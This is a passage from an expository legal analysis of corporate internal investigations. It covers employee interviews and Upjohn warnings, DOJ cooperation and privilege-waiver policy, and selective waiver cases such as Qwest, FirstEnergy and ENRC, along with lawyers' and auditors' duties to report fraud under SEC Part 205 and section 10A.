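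### What happened to Broadcom's finance chief

On 1 June 2006 two Irell lawyers interviewed Ruehle in his office about the stock options. Shareholders had already sued him personally over them, and two days earlier Broadcom's general counsel had invited staff with concerns about the lawsuits to contact Irell. Irell had also represented Ruehle in an earlier case. He later testified that he thought the interviewers were acting at least partly as his lawyers.

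Irell's lawyers testified that they had given Ruehle an Upjohn warning. He did not remember one, and they had made no note of it. In late June Irell advised him to find his own lawyer. By then he had given his account, which the firm passed to the auditors and later, with Broadcom's permission, to the government. A grand jury indicted him in June 2008.

The trial judge, Cormac Carney, refused to let prosecutors use what Ruehle had told Irell. He also asked the California State Bar to consider disciplining the firm for its conflicts of interest, as ABA Journal's *Judge Refers Irell to State Bar, Says Ethics Rules ‘Not Aspirational’* reports.

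The appeals court reversed the ban on the evidence in September 2009. It accepted that Irell had been Ruehle's lawyer as well as the company's, and did not disturb Carney's finding on the warning. But Ruehle had to prove that he had spoken in confidence, and he admitted knowing that Irell would give the facts to the auditors. It did not matter that he never expected the facts to reach prosecutors. The court also held that a lawyer's breach of state professional rules could not keep the evidence out of a federal trial. Carney later dismissed the case against Ruehle over prosecutors' treatment of witnesses.

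An employee may therefore be unable to keep a statement out of court even if the lawyer failed to give a proper warning. The Ninth Circuit stressed that Ruehle was no ordinary employee, because he had helped plan the inquiry and introduced Irell to the auditors. A junior employee who knew nothing about the auditors would have a better argument that the conversation was confidential. But several other appeals courts use stricter tests, under which the privilege over conversations about an employee's work generally belongs to the company.

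### Naming the individuals

In 2015 the Justice Department gave companies a stronger reason to pass on what their employees had said. *Individual Accountability for Corporate Wrongdoing* (Yates, 2015), issued by Deputy Attorney General Sally Yates, required companies seeking any cooperation credit to hand over every relevant fact about the individuals involved, whatever their rank. The rule covered both civil and criminal cases, and government lawyers were to focus on individuals from the start. Yates justified the policy as a way to deter crime and hold the right people responsible.

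Yates's successors relaxed the rule in 2018, so that companies did not have to trace every clerk who had processed a payment, but restored it in 2021. Like the 2018 version, the current CEP asks for evidence about individuals "substantially involved", according to AGG's *DOJ Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. The department's general charging principles still refer to everyone involved. A company that needs the credit will probably name people in doubtful cases too.

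The company must also tie each fact to its source, so prosecutors may learn which employee described a meeting or explained an email, even if its lawyers' notes stay privileged. Mondaq's *DOJ Issues Policy on Holding Individuals Accountable for Corporate Malfeasance* questions whether companies and their lawyers should do this much "finger pointing" at employees.

Firms often dismiss the people they name as well, because remediation includes discipline. Deutsche Bank dismissed Black in early 2015, after he had talked, because New York's financial regulator insisted on it. He would also have lost his job if he had refused to talk.

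### Deutsche Bank's investigation for the government

In April 2010 the CFTC wrote to Deutsche Bank, asking it to investigate "voluntarily". Ricciardi testified that the bank could choose only how much to cooperate, because refusing would have been ruinous. The regulators asked for weekly updates. At a meeting that November, CFTC officials told the law firm Paul Weiss to interview several employees again, in person and before Thanksgiving, along with colleagues those employees dealt with regularly. The firm interviewed one of these colleagues, Black, on 22 November.

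Over the next four years the government continued to direct the work. The bank asked the government's permission before interviewing Black for a fourth time, and an official told a Paul Weiss partner to question another employee the way a prosecutor would. The government did not itself interview anyone at Deutsche Bank until late 2013. By then Paul Weiss had given the government summaries of its own interviews, including a detailed account of what Black had said.

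A jury later convicted Black and another trader, Matthew Connolly, of fraud. Black asked the court to throw out his conviction, arguing that the government had in effect forced him to testify against himself. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits compelled self-incrimination, but it restrains only the government, so a private employer can normally tell staff to talk or leave. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use statements that police officers had made under threat of dismissal. The same protection applies to a private company's employees if the company's conduct is fairly attributable to the government.

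Judge Colleen McMahon found that this condition was met because the government had outsourced its investigation to Deutsche Bank and Black had spoken under threat of dismissal. She was "deeply troubled" by the possibility that the government did this routinely. Her finding rested partly on the fact that prosecutors declined to show what they had investigated themselves. She distinguished the case from an earlier one involving the insurance broker Marsh & McLennan, in which an appeals court had found no evidence that New York's attorney general had forced or steered the company's interviews.

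Black still lost the motion. His compelled statements were grounds for overturning the conviction only if prosecutors had made real use of them, directly or indirectly, and McMahon found that they had not. Black had denied wrongdoing in the interviews, and prosecutors never showed his denials to the grand jury or the trial jury. They had his messages from the bank and similar information from three cooperating colleagues. He had also repeated his account to prosecutors in 2013. McMahon concluded that he would have been convicted even if he had never spoken to Paul Weiss.

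The ruling can help a defendant whose statements contributed something new. In a related case against two former traders at Rabobank, a Dutch bank, a witness had read testimony that a British regulator had compelled from them. He passed on details he could only have learned from it, and an FBI agent repeated some of them to the grand jury. The appeals court dismissed the indictment. Prosecutors can usually avoid such a dismissal by keeping independent sources for their evidence, and they can avoid the *Garrity* problem by letting the company decide whom to interview and when.

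Black and Connolly won their appeal in January 2022 on a different ground. The court found that prosecutors had not proved the bank's LIBOR submissions were false, because they had not shown that the bank could not have borrowed at those rates (Justia's summary of *United States v. Connolly*, 2022).

### Is the arrangement fair?

Companies can often find the facts much faster than the government, and prosecutors need their help to hold individuals to account. Deutsche Bank's evidence was spread over several countries, some with strict data privacy laws. The bank selected documents, translated some and helped prosecutors to interview foreign staff. The department credited it in the DPA with saving "significant resources". McMahon accepted that this help was useful in such a large and technical case, but held that convenience could not outweigh a defendant's constitutional rights.

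The burden of an internal investigation falls unevenly on employees. A senior executive is more likely to have a personal lawyer and to understand that the company may give prosecutors what they say in an interview. A junior employee may get an hour's notice and a warning they barely understand. A company can narrow this gap by paying for employees to have separate lawyers, although prosecutors once pressed the accounting firm KPMG to limit such payments.

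Employees also have reason to doubt investigators whom the company pays, because lawyers close to management may be reluctant to find fault with the people who hire them. Yates said in a November 2015 speech that companies seeking credit should make their investigations independent. Under the SEC's Seaboard Report, the agency considers whether the lawyers had previously worked for management. Irell had worked for management, yet prosecutors were willing to rely on its lawyers' evidence.

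At Deutsche Bank, the worry was that the lawyers had too much reason to please the government. Prosecutors argued that Paul Weiss could not have been acting for them because it was loyal to the bank. McMahon answered that the bank's interest in cooperating matched the government's interest in having someone else do its work. Those interests did match on the evidence against individual traders, but not on the bank's own guilt. In its written report, Paul Weiss argued that a conviction would hurt people who had known nothing of the misconduct. Lawyers making that argument have little reason to dwell on what senior managers should have noticed.

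None of this proves that the lawyers distorted the facts. Government notes from December 2012 suggest that Paul Weiss passed on both Black's messages and his innocent explanation of them. But a company facing ruin may accept a legal theory that an employee would contest. Deutsche Bank settled in 2015, in an agreement that covered more than the two traders' conduct, without testing in court whether its submissions were false. Black and Connolly challenged that claim in court and won almost seven years after the settlement.

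## Does cooperation require giving up legal privilege?

Since 2008 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to ask companies to waive attorney-client privilege in return for cooperation credit. Prosecutors ask for the facts instead. But a company learns many of those facts from interviews its lawyers conduct, and if it tells prosecutors what an employee said, it may lose protection for the record of that interview. Investors, customers and former employees can then demand the record for their own court cases.

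American law protects these records through the attorney-client privilege, which Upjohn claimed, and work product protection, which covers what lawyers prepare because they expect litigation, such as interview notes and memos. A company usually loses the privilege by telling any outsider what was said, but it loses work product protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way that makes it likely to reach one.

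### Waiver as a mark of cooperation

Eric Holder's June 1999 memorandum for the Department of Justice, *Bringing Criminal Charges Against Corporations*, allowed prosecutors to consider whether a company had waived attorney-client privilege and work-product protection when judging its cooperation. A waiver let them obtain statements without negotiating immunity or a cooperation deal with each witness. It also helped them check whether the company had told them everything.

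The memorandum did not make waiver "an absolute requirement". Prosecutors were normally to seek only the factual part of an internal investigation and any legal advice given at the time of the misconduct. Except in unusual circumstances, they were not to seek advice about how to respond to the government's investigation. They could also count it against a company if the company appeared to be protecting guilty employees, for example by paying their legal fees.

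The Justice Department kept nearly all of this wording when Larry Thompson, the Deputy Attorney General, revised the memorandum in January 2003. Thompson was more concerned with companies that claimed to cooperate while obstructing investigators, and he told prosecutors to examine the "authenticity" of their cooperation. He also made his factors binding, while Holder had let prosecutors ignore his, according to *United States v. Stein*, an article in a Federalist Society journal.

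Defence lawyers thought the assurances meant little. Ben-Veniste and Rubin, in *DOJ Reaffirms and Expands Aggressive Corporate Cooperation Guidelines*, called Holder's text an "all but explicit requirement" to waive. A company facing an indictment that might destroy it would be unlikely to refuse just to find out whether prosecutors really regarded waiver as optional.

### The "culture of waiver" surveys

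In January 2006, business groups and lawyers' associations tried to measure the pressure on firms to give up legal privilege. They asked in-house and outside lawyers about their experience of government investigations, and reported the answers in *The Decline Of the Attorney-Client Privilege in the Corporate Context*, from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL).

Almost three-quarters of both in-house and outside lawyers agreed that a "culture of waiver" had developed, in which agencies thought it reasonable to expect companies to waive their protections broadly. Among lawyers whose companies or clients had been investigated in the previous five years, about 30% of in-house lawyers and 51% of outside lawyers said the government had expected a waiver in return for better treatment.

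These figures probably overstate how common the pressure was, because few lawyers replied and those who had been asked for a waiver had more reason to do so. The Association of Corporate Counsel emailed about 4,700 senior in-house lawyers, and 566 (12%) replied. Replies from other groups' contacts brought the in-house total to 676. The defence lawyers' association emailed 13,000 members, and the organisers also offered the survey to about 5,000 members of the American Bar Association, but only 538 outside lawyers replied. The organisers claimed more than 1,400 replies in all, though their own counts add up to 1,214.

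The organisers were also campaigning to change the policy. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Lawyers Launch Attack on “Culture of Waiver”* (2006) describes a coordinated effort timed for a congressional hearing that March. The organisers acknowledged that they were not statisticians and could not vouch for the sample being representative of the profession. The main question invited lawyers to agree with a complaint many of them already had.

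The headline result also covers lawyers with no direct experience, since only about 40% of the in-house respondents worked for companies that had been investigated. If 30% of those lawyers had encountered an expectation of waiver, that would be roughly 80 people. They were describing the SEC, state attorneys general and other agencies as well as federal prosecutors, and two lawyers may have described the same case.

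The surveys are still reasonable evidence that some prosecutors asked for waivers. Among investigated respondents, 55% of outside lawyers and 27% of in-house lawyers reported a direct or indirect request, and few said they had only inferred one. Officials most often requested written reports of internal investigations.

*Of Coerced Waiver, Government Leverage, and Corporate Loyalty*, a law article, defends the policy by arguing that the threat of prosecution alone cannot make a waiver coercive, because otherwise plea bargains would be unenforceable too. But an individual who pleads guilty does not normally have to reveal what they told their lawyer, so the comparison does not fully answer the complaint that waivers are coerced. The article adds that waivers may have become more common for other reasons.

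### KPMG and its employees' legal fees

The legal-fees rule failed in court before the waiver rule was abandoned. KPMG, the accounting firm, had usually paid the legal costs of partners and employees who got into trouble over their work. In 2004 federal prosecutors in Manhattan, who were investigating tax shelters the firm had sold, asked its lawyers whether it planned to pay its people's fees and referred to the Thompson memorandum.

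In response to the government's hint, KPMG capped the legal fees it would cover at $400,000 a person, paid them only for people who cooperated with the government, and stopped paying for anyone who was indicted. In 2005 it signed a deferred prosecution agreement and paid $456 million. Prosecutors charged a group of its former partners and employees, who had to fund their own defence in an exceptionally large and complicated case.

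Judge Lewis Kaplan ruled in 2006 that the prosecutors had violated the defendants' constitutional rights, and in 2007 he dismissed the charges against 13 of them. The federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal in *United States v. Stein* on 28 August 2008. A private firm can normally refuse to pay an employee's lawyer without raising a constitutional question, but the court found that KPMG had changed its policy under overwhelming government pressure, which made the government responsible. The court held that the government had interfered with the defendants' Sixth Amendment right to counsel, and that only dismissal would put them back where they would have been without that interference.

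A similar finding about Deutsche Bank did not help Gavin Black, because his interviews had not affected the trial. By contrast, the KPMG defendants could show that losing payment of their legal fees had damaged their defence.

### From waiver to facts

By late 2006 Kaplan's ruling and a bill by Senator Arlen Specter had put the department under pressure. Law Journal Newsletters' *The McNulty Memorandum* (2007) describes both as influential attacks on Thompson's policy. The Sentencing Commission had already changed its position. In 2004 it had added a comment to its guidelines under which companies did not need to waive privilege to earn a lower culpability score, unless a waiver was necessary for thorough disclosure. It deleted the comment effective November 2006.

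The Justice Department replaced Thompson's rules that December with a memorandum by Deputy Attorney General Paul McNulty. Prosecutors could now request privileged material only if they had a "legitimate need" for it, and convenience was not enough. They also had to consider whether they could get the information another way and how a waiver could harm the company.

McNulty divided the material into two categories. The first was factual, such as witness statements and chronologies. To request it, a prosecutor needed written approval from the local US Attorney, who had to consult the head of the Criminal Division. Prosecutors could hold a refusal against the company. The second was legal advice and lawyers' own opinions, which prosecutors were to request only rarely and with the Deputy Attorney General's approval. They could not hold a refusal to provide this material against the company, but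 they could give the company credit for agreeing.

That distinction offered little protection, because a company that refuses to hand over its lawyers' advice is worse off than one that earns credit for doing so, even if nobody formally counts the refusal against it. The approval rules also did not apply when a company offered a waiver without being asked. In the 2006 surveys, more than a quarter of the reasons lawyers gave for their clients' waivers were expectations that officials had never stated, which controls on requests could not address.

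McNulty also told prosecutors to generally ignore whether a company was paying its employees' legal fees, except in very rare cases where it did so to obstruct the investigation.

Specter was not satisfied and introduced another bill in January 2007. According to the Congressional Research Service (2007), it would have barred federal officials from demanding waivers or pressing companies to stop paying employees' legal fees, and from considering waivers or fee payments when deciding whether to charge a company. The House passed a similar bill. The threat of legislation seems to have pushed the department to promise new rules at a congressional hearing in July 2008. SEC Actions (2008) describes the revision as an attempt to prevent the bill from passing.

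Deputy Attorney General Mark Filip announced that revision on 28 August 2008, the same day as the *Stein* ruling. The Department of Justice (2008) put it in the manual for federal prosecutors instead of another memorandum. Under the revision, credit depends on whether a company has disclosed the relevant facts in good time, and a fact earns the same credit whether or not it appears in a privileged document.

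If a company's lawyers interview 20 employees, for example, prosecutors must not ask for the notes, but they may ask for the relevant facts the lawyers learned, unless the company has already supplied them in another form. A company that withholds those facts gets no credit for disclosure, whatever its reason. Prosecutors may seek the relevant legal advice if the company argues in its defence that it followed that advice, or if it used the lawyers to further a crime.

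Filip also barred prosecutors from considering whether a company pays its employees' legal fees, according to Faegre Drinker's *Key Changes to Guidelines for Investigating and Charging Corporations* (2008). Supporters of a statute kept pushing for one for a time, because a later Deputy Attorney General could rewrite the manual. The Congressional Research Service's *Prosecutorial Discretion in the Context of Corporate Attorney-Client Relations* (2010) lists new bills in both houses, but none became law.

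The current CEP follows Filip. In LexBlog's summary, it requires a company to disclose "all facts and non-privileged evidence" relevant to the misconduct and to attribute the facts to specific sources. The word "non-privileged" limits the evidence a company must produce, but not the facts it must disclose.

### Why the problem outlived the rule change

Privilege does not cover the facts themselves, so a company can say that a manager approved a bribe on 3 March without revealing any conversation. Protecting privilege becomes harder when prosecutors want to know how the company knows. If the source is an email, the company can hand it over, but if the only source is an interview, the company has to say that a particular employee told its lawyers about the approval, which reveals part of a privileged conversation.

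The company can avoid this by having the employee talk to prosecutors directly. But employees can refuse to answer prosecutors, and former staff or people abroad may be out of reach. In those cases the lawyers' account may be the only one available.

Companies would worry less if they could show the material to prosecutors and keep it from everyone else, which lawyers call selective waiver. In *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978), the federal appeals court in St Louis allowed this. Diversified was accused of keeping a slush fund to bribe its customers' purchasing staff. It had its lawyers investigate, and gave their report to the SEC in response to a subpoena. When a customer sued and asked for the report, the court held that Diversified had waived its privilege only with respect to the SEC. The judges feared that companies would otherwise stop hiring outside lawyers to investigate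 them.

Nearly every other federal appeals court to consider selective waiver has rejected it. Qwest, a telecoms company under investigation for accounting fraud, gave the Justice Department and the SEC more than 220,000 pages of privileged material under written confidentiality agreements. Shareholders suing the company asked for the same pages, and in 2006 the appeals court in Denver ordered Qwest to produce them. The court saw no evidence that companies needed selective waiver to cooperate, since Qwest had cooperated without any assurance that the court would recognise it. The agreements had also left the agencies considerable freedom to use and share the documents.

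The appeals court for the western states went the same way in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012). A lawyer for the heirs of Superman's creators, who was not himself a suspect, had complained to federal prosecutors that someone had stolen files from his office. Prosecutors subpoenaed the files and promised not to pass them to outsiders. DC Comics, which was fighting the heirs in court, then obtained them. The judges reasoned that the privilege exists to encourage people to speak frankly to their lawyers, not to the government, and that Congress could pass a statute to encourage the latter if it wished. Congress had passed a new rule on waiver in 2008 without including selective waiver.

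Under the 2008 rule, a company that deliberately gives a federal agency some privileged documents does not have to give its opponents its other privileged documents on the same subject, unless fairness requires the two sets to be read together. Qwest had withheld another 390,000 pages from the agencies, and the plaintiffs did not get those.

The Denver court interprets the privilege persuasively, but its argument is weaker as a prediction of how companies will behave. Qwest's decision shows that a company in serious trouble will hand over records despite the risk. It does not show what a company will do when nobody is investigating it yet. That company can keep its records private by staying silent, so the risk of lawsuits matters more to its decision. In-house lawyers in the 2006 surveys said that 15% of government investigations had led to related private suits.

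### How much can a company say aloud?

Lawyers responded to these rulings by describing interviews to the government orally and withholding their notes. *SEC v. Herrera* (2017) showed the limits of that method. General Cable, an American wire manufacturer, had found accounting errors at its Brazilian business, and its law firm, Morgan Lewis, investigated. The firm's lawyers gave SEC staff "oral downloads" of what 12 witnesses had told them. The SEC later sued two former executives, who asked for the firm's interview notes and memos.

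A federal magistrate judge in Miami ordered the firm to produce its records for those 12 witnesses. He saw no real difference between handing an adversary an interview memo and reading or summarising it aloud. The ruling does not bind other courts. Telling prosecutors the lawyers' conclusions without repeating what each witness said would probably be safer, but it would give them less of the detail they reward.

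Former employees have a fair claim to these interview records. If the government uses a company's account of an interview against someone, that person has good reason to check whether the account is accurate. A broad rule of selective waiver would let the government hear evidence that the defendant could not see.

Companies have had more success protecting records they never shared. FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, began two internal investigations in 2020 after federal prosecutors charged the speaker of the state's House of Representatives with taking the company's money in return for a bailout law. Shareholders sued and asked for the investigation files. The trial court ordered the company to hand them over, finding that it had investigated mainly for business reasons, such as deciding whom to dismiss.

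On 3 October 2025 the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Ohio, vacated that order. It did so by writ of mandamus, an exceptional remedy that lets an appeals court correct a trial judge before the case ends. The court justified this step by the need for "predictable and certain" standards (Goldstein and Kutcher, 2025, *6th Circ. FirstEnergy Ruling Protects Key Legal Privileges*). It held that both protections covered the files because the company had hired lawyers to find out whether it had broken the law and what consequences it might face. The company's later use of the findings for business decisions did not change this (McGuireWoods, 2025, *Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Privilege and Work Product Principles for High-Stakes Internal Investigations*).

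The court added that there is "no such thing as legal advice without facts", so the lawyers' fact-finding was protected along with their advice. It also rejected the shareholders' argument that the company had waived its protections by what it told others. Mondaq's *Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Privilege Protections During Internal Investigations* concludes that companies must be careful about what they tell the government, opponents in litigation and auditors, and must sometimes refuse to answer.

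FirstEnergy therefore makes it safer for a company to investigate itself, but not to share the results. The Sixth Circuit rejected selective waiver in 2002, in a case about the hospital company Columbia/HCA, and that ruling still stands.

### ENRC and the English approach

English law protects early interviews less than American law does, but it makes sharing them less risky. The leading case concerns ENRC, a mining company with operations in Kazakhstan and Africa. In December 2010 a whistleblower alleged corruption, and the company hired lawyers and forensic accountants to investigate. It discussed reporting itself to the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), but the talks broke down and the SFO opened a criminal investigation in April 2013. The SFO then demanded the interview notes and the accountants' work.

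The High Court ordered ENRC to hand over most of the documents in 2017. The Court of Appeal reversed this in September 2018. It held that litigation privilege applied because ENRC had good reason to expect a prosecution when it began investigating. This privilege covers documents made mainly for legal proceedings that a party reasonably expects. The SFO argued that a company preparing to share its findings was not preparing for litigation. The judges replied that trying to avoid a prosecution is as much a part of litigation as defending against one. They also thought it was in the public interest for companies to be able to investigate allegations before approaching a prosecutor without losing privilege.

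The ruling does not help companies that investigate before a prosecution seems likely. They must rely on legal advice privilege, which an English precedent from 2003 limits to communications with employees whom the company has authorised to seek advice from its lawyers. An interview with an ordinary salesperson, which Upjohn would protect in the United States, may not qualify. The Court of Appeal saw force in the criticism of this rule but said only the Supreme Court could change it.

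English courts accept limited waiver, so a company can give the SFO a privileged document for a stated purpose and still withhold it from a private claimant. But the SFO may have to disclose the document to individuals it prosecutes if it would help their defence. In 2018 the High Court criticised the SFO for accepting oral summaries of a company's interviews and not pressing for the full notes, which a former employee wanted for his trial.

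English companies have less to fear from private lawsuits than American ones when they waive privilege, but they may face more pressure to waive it. The Serious Fraud Office rewards a waiver but doesn't penalise a valid refusal. The US Justice Department took the same approach to lawyers' advice under the McNulty memo, until the Filip memo ended the practice in 2008.

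## Must a firm's lawyers and auditors report what they find?

A lawyer who advises a listed American company and finds strong evidence of fraud must report it to the company's leaders, but does not have to tell the authorities. The company's auditor must also first report internally, but may have to go to the SEC if the board fails to act. Both duties bring evidence to directors who might not otherwise have seen it and can then decide whether the company should report itself.

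### Enron and its lawyers

Lawyers' duty to report came out of the collapse of Enron, a Texas energy company that had used outside partnerships to hide debts and losses. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice-president, warned the chairman that accounting scandals might destroy the company. She advised him not to let Vinson & Elkins, Enron's main outside law firm, investigate, because it had worked on some of the deals. Enron hired the firm anyway and agreed that the firm would not second-guess the accountants. In October the firm advised that Enron did not need a wider independent investigation. Enron announced a large loss the next day and filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

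Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 307 ordered the SEC to set minimum standards for lawyers who represent listed companies before the agency. Lee (2022), in *Remarks by Commissioner Lee at PLI's Corporate Governance*, recounts the senators' reasons. Senator John Edwards said that lawyers were almost always present when executives and accountants broke the law. He thought these lawyers forgot who their client was because they dealt every day with the chief executive who had hired them, not with the shareholders.

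### Up the ladder

The SEC adopted its rule, Part 205, in January 2003. It applies to lawyers inside or outside a company who deal with the SEC on the company's behalf or advise on documents they know will be filed there. According to the SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003), the American Bar Association (ABA) wanted to cover only lawyers with significant responsibility for securities compliance. Fifty academics replied that managers could then evade the rule by keeping lawyers' signatures off the filings.

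Suppose a lawyer who is helping to draft an annual report sees emails suggesting that the company has recorded sales its customers never agreed to. Under the SEC's *Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys Appearing and Practicing Before the Commission* (2003), she would go through these steps:

1. She decides whether she has evidence of a "material violation", which can be a serious breach of securities law, of directors' and managers' duties to the company, or of a similar law. The evidence must be credible, and strong enough that a prudent and competent lawyer could not reasonably avoid concluding that a violation was likely.
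2. She immediately tells the chief legal officer, or both that officer and the chief executive. The chief legal officer must inquire and tell her the result.
3. If she does not get an appropriate response within a reasonable time, she tells the board's audit committee. If there is none, she goes to another committee of independent directors or to the full board. She can go straight to the directors if telling the executives would be futile.
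4. If the directors do not respond appropriately either, she must explain to them and to the executives why she thinks so.

Her duty ends there, so she doesn't have to resign or contact the SEC. She may tell the SEC what she knows if she reasonably believes this is necessary to prevent serious financial harm to the company or its investors, or to repair such harm if the company used her services in the violation.

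A response is appropriate if it leaves the lawyer reasonably believing that there was no violation or that the company has dealt with it. The company can also, with the directors' consent, have another lawyer review the evidence, as long as it then carries out that lawyer's recommendations or is advised that it has an arguable defence. It can therefore satisfy the rule without determining whether it broke the law.

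The rule does not require the company to report itself, either. A company that stops a bribery scheme, dismisses those responsible and improves its controls may have responded appropriately without telling anyone outside. After an accounting fraud, the company will usually also have to correct its published accounts, which makes the problem public.

Some lawyers can pass the duty to others. A junior lawyer need only tell a supervisor. Lawyers whom the chief legal officer hires to investigate the evidence are exempt if they report back and the officer passes the results to the directors. The officer need not tell the directors if both the officer and the lawyers reasonably believe that there was no violation. A company can set up a special compliance committee of directors. A lawyer who reports to that committee does not have to judge the company's response, and the committee can vote to notify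 the SEC if the company ignores its recommendations.

### The abandoned "noisy withdrawal"

The SEC's original proposal of November 2002 went further. It applied when an outside lawyer got no appropriate response and believed that a continuing or imminent violation would cause substantial financial harm. According to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Rule on Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys*, the lawyer would have had to stop acting for the company, tell the SEC that the withdrawal was for "professional" reasons, and disown any affected filings. Lawyers call this a noisy withdrawal because it lets the SEC guess what is wrong without revealing confidences.

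A notice like that would have changed how a company weighed reporting itself, because detection would surely be much more likely once the company's own lawyer had alerted the SEC.

The SEC received 167 comment letters on the proposal, and many dealt with noisy withdrawal. Some argued that the SEC had no authority to require it. Others warned that the rule's reporting and disclosure requirements might make companies avoid legal advice and internal investigations, so that some violations would never come to light. In January 2003 the SEC postponed the requirement and suggested an alternative, under which the company itself would have to disclose that its lawyer had withdrawn, but it adopted neither.

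One reply to the bar is that the lawyer's client is the company, so a manager has no right to keep a secret from the board. That justifies reporting up the ladder but not telling the SEC. Supporters of reporting to the SEC can point out that privilege does not protect conversations a client uses to commit a continuing fraud. Lee adds that privilege exists to encourage obedience to the law and should not be an end in itself.

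These replies are strongest when the fraud is clear. If a company and its lawyer honestly disagree about whether a transaction is legal, the lawyer's belief alone could trigger a government investigation. A cautious company might then tell its lawyers less or choose more compliant ones. New Jersey offers a partial test, because its professional rules already require lawyers to alert the authorities when necessary to prevent a client's crime or fraud from causing serious financial injury. Companies there still consult lawyers, but that is weak evidence if lawyers seldom act on the duty.

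### The bar changes its own rules

In August 2003 the ABA amended its Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which have no force until a state adopts them, often with changes. Under the amended Rule 1.13, a lawyer for any organisation who knows that someone in it is breaking the law, in a way likely to injure it substantially, must refer the matter to higher authority within the organisation, unless the lawyer reasonably believes that this is not in its best interest. Before the amendment, referral was only one of several options. If the board fails to deal with a clear violation, the lawyer may now reveal it outside the organisation to protect the organisation from substantial injury.

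Rule 1.6, on confidentiality, already allowed lawyers to reveal information to prevent death or serious physical harm, and the 2003 amendment extended this to financial harm. A lawyer may disclose a client's crime or fraud to prevent or repair substantial losses to others, but only if the client used the lawyer's services to commit it.

GlobalCapital's *Derivatives, Issuers & Counsel* describes the SEC's rule as similar to the ABA's rule on organisations, but the SEC's duty begins with strong evidence of a violation, while the ABA's begins only when a lawyer knows of one. A lawyer can therefore more easily escape the ABA's duty by not asking questions.

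States have different rules on whether lawyers may disclose a client's wrongdoing to outsiders. New Jersey sometimes requires it, while California generally does not let lawyers reveal a client's financial fraud. The SEC maintains that Part 205 overrides conflicting state rules, and at least two tribunals have agreed, according to *Ethics Issues for SEC Practitioners* (Sasser, Karr and colleagues, 2022).

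### A rule without cases

Lee said in March 2022 that the SEC had never brought a case under Part 205. Simon Lorne, the chief legal officer of the investment firm Millennium Management, had noticed the same thing when the rule was 14 years old. In *Reflections on the Lawyer's Duty of Confidence*, he wrote that many law firms' procedures for following the rule had probably fallen into disuse.

The SEC does punish lawyers for other things. Sasser and colleagues, who worked in its general counsel's office, counted 371 suspensions of lawyers since 1994. In recent years the most common reason was deceiving investors.

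In June 2022 Ronald Prague, the general counsel of the software company Synchronoss, settled SEC charges over misleading the auditors and contributing to false company records. He paid $25,000 and accepted a suspension. Prague had known that a big customer repeatedly denied agreeing to a purchase for which Synchronoss had recorded $4.35 million in revenue. He said nothing when the finance chief told the audit committee that the money was collectible, and he later signed the minutes. His might have seemed a natural first case under Part 205, but the SEC was able to punish him without it.

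Privilege may partly explain the lack of cases. To prove that a lawyer failed to report, the SEC would have to show what the lawyer knew and told the client, and the company can usually withhold those conversations. The wording of the rule also makes it hard to prove that a lawyer had to act. Even without cases, some lawyers seem to follow the rule. Lee knew of some who had reported up the ladder and prompted internal investigations, though she described this evidence as anecdotal.

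Lawyers who report can lose their jobs. Sanford Wadler, general counsel of the laboratory supplier Bio-Rad, told its audit committee in 2013 that he suspected bribery in China. Outside lawyers found no evidence, and Bio-Rad dismissed him within months. In 2017 a jury awarded him about $11 million for retaliation, although an appeals court later overturned part of the award. He could use confidential documents to prove his case partly because Part 205 allows it. A lawyer with less seniority or savings might reasonably doubt that a lawsuit years later would make up for losing a job.

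### Why auditors can end up at the SEC

An auditor checks a company's accounts for the benefit of investors, and US federal law recognises no privilege between accountants and their clients. Congress therefore found it easier to require auditors to report outside the company. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, added in 1995, applies when a listed company's auditor comes across a possible illegal act.

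The auditor must work out whether the act is likely to have happened and how it affects the accounts. It must then tell management and make sure the audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly trivial. It must report to the full board if the effect on the accounts is material, senior managers have not taken timely and appropriate action, and the auditor expects to have to depart from its standard opinion or resign.

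The board then has one business day to inform the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If the copy does not arrive, the auditor must give its own report to the SEC within another business day, even if it resigns.

Such reports are rare. The SEC received roughly 30 between 1996 and 2003, or about four a year from the auditors of more than 10,000 companies. Auditors may be missing offences or deciding too readily that managers have dealt with them. But the number would also be low if the threat of a report were working, because a board can avoid one by investigating and correcting the problem.

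Auditors' less formal power to refuse to sign a company's accounts probably matters more. A listed company has to file audited accounts, so if its auditor won't sign them until the directors have properly investigated an allegation, the directors have a deadline. They often have to share what their lawyers find with the auditor, as Broadcom did with Ernst & Young, and the company then risks losing privilege over its interviews.

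The SEC has enforced section 10A against auditors. In 2005 the accounting firm KPMG paid about $22.5 million to settle claims over its audits of the photocopier maker Xerox, including a claim that it had failed to meet its section 10A duties.

Outside the United States, many accountants follow a code written by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants. Since July 2017, its standard on non-compliance with laws and regulations has required auditors to raise suspected offences with the client's management and board, then consider whether to inform an authority. They may do so without the client's consent where the law allows. A 2012 draft would have required some disclosures, but the standards board made them optional after objections.

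In June 2023 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, proposed that auditors should look harder for illegal acts. They would have had to identify the laws that could materially affect the accounts if broken, including indirectly through fines, and assess the risk that the company had broken them. The existing standard, which dates from the 1980s, requires much less work on laws with only an indirect effect. Audit firms and companies complained that accountants would have to make legal judgements and that audits would cost far more.

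*PCAOB Sets Aside Noncompliance With Laws and Regulations for Now* (Ho 2024) reports that the PCAOB said in November 2024 it would take no further action on the proposal that year. Thomson Reuters' *In a Win for Audit Firms, PCAOB Withdraws Transparency Rules* quotes Lynn Turner, a former SEC chief accountant, citing the shelved project as an example of audit firms prevailing over investors.

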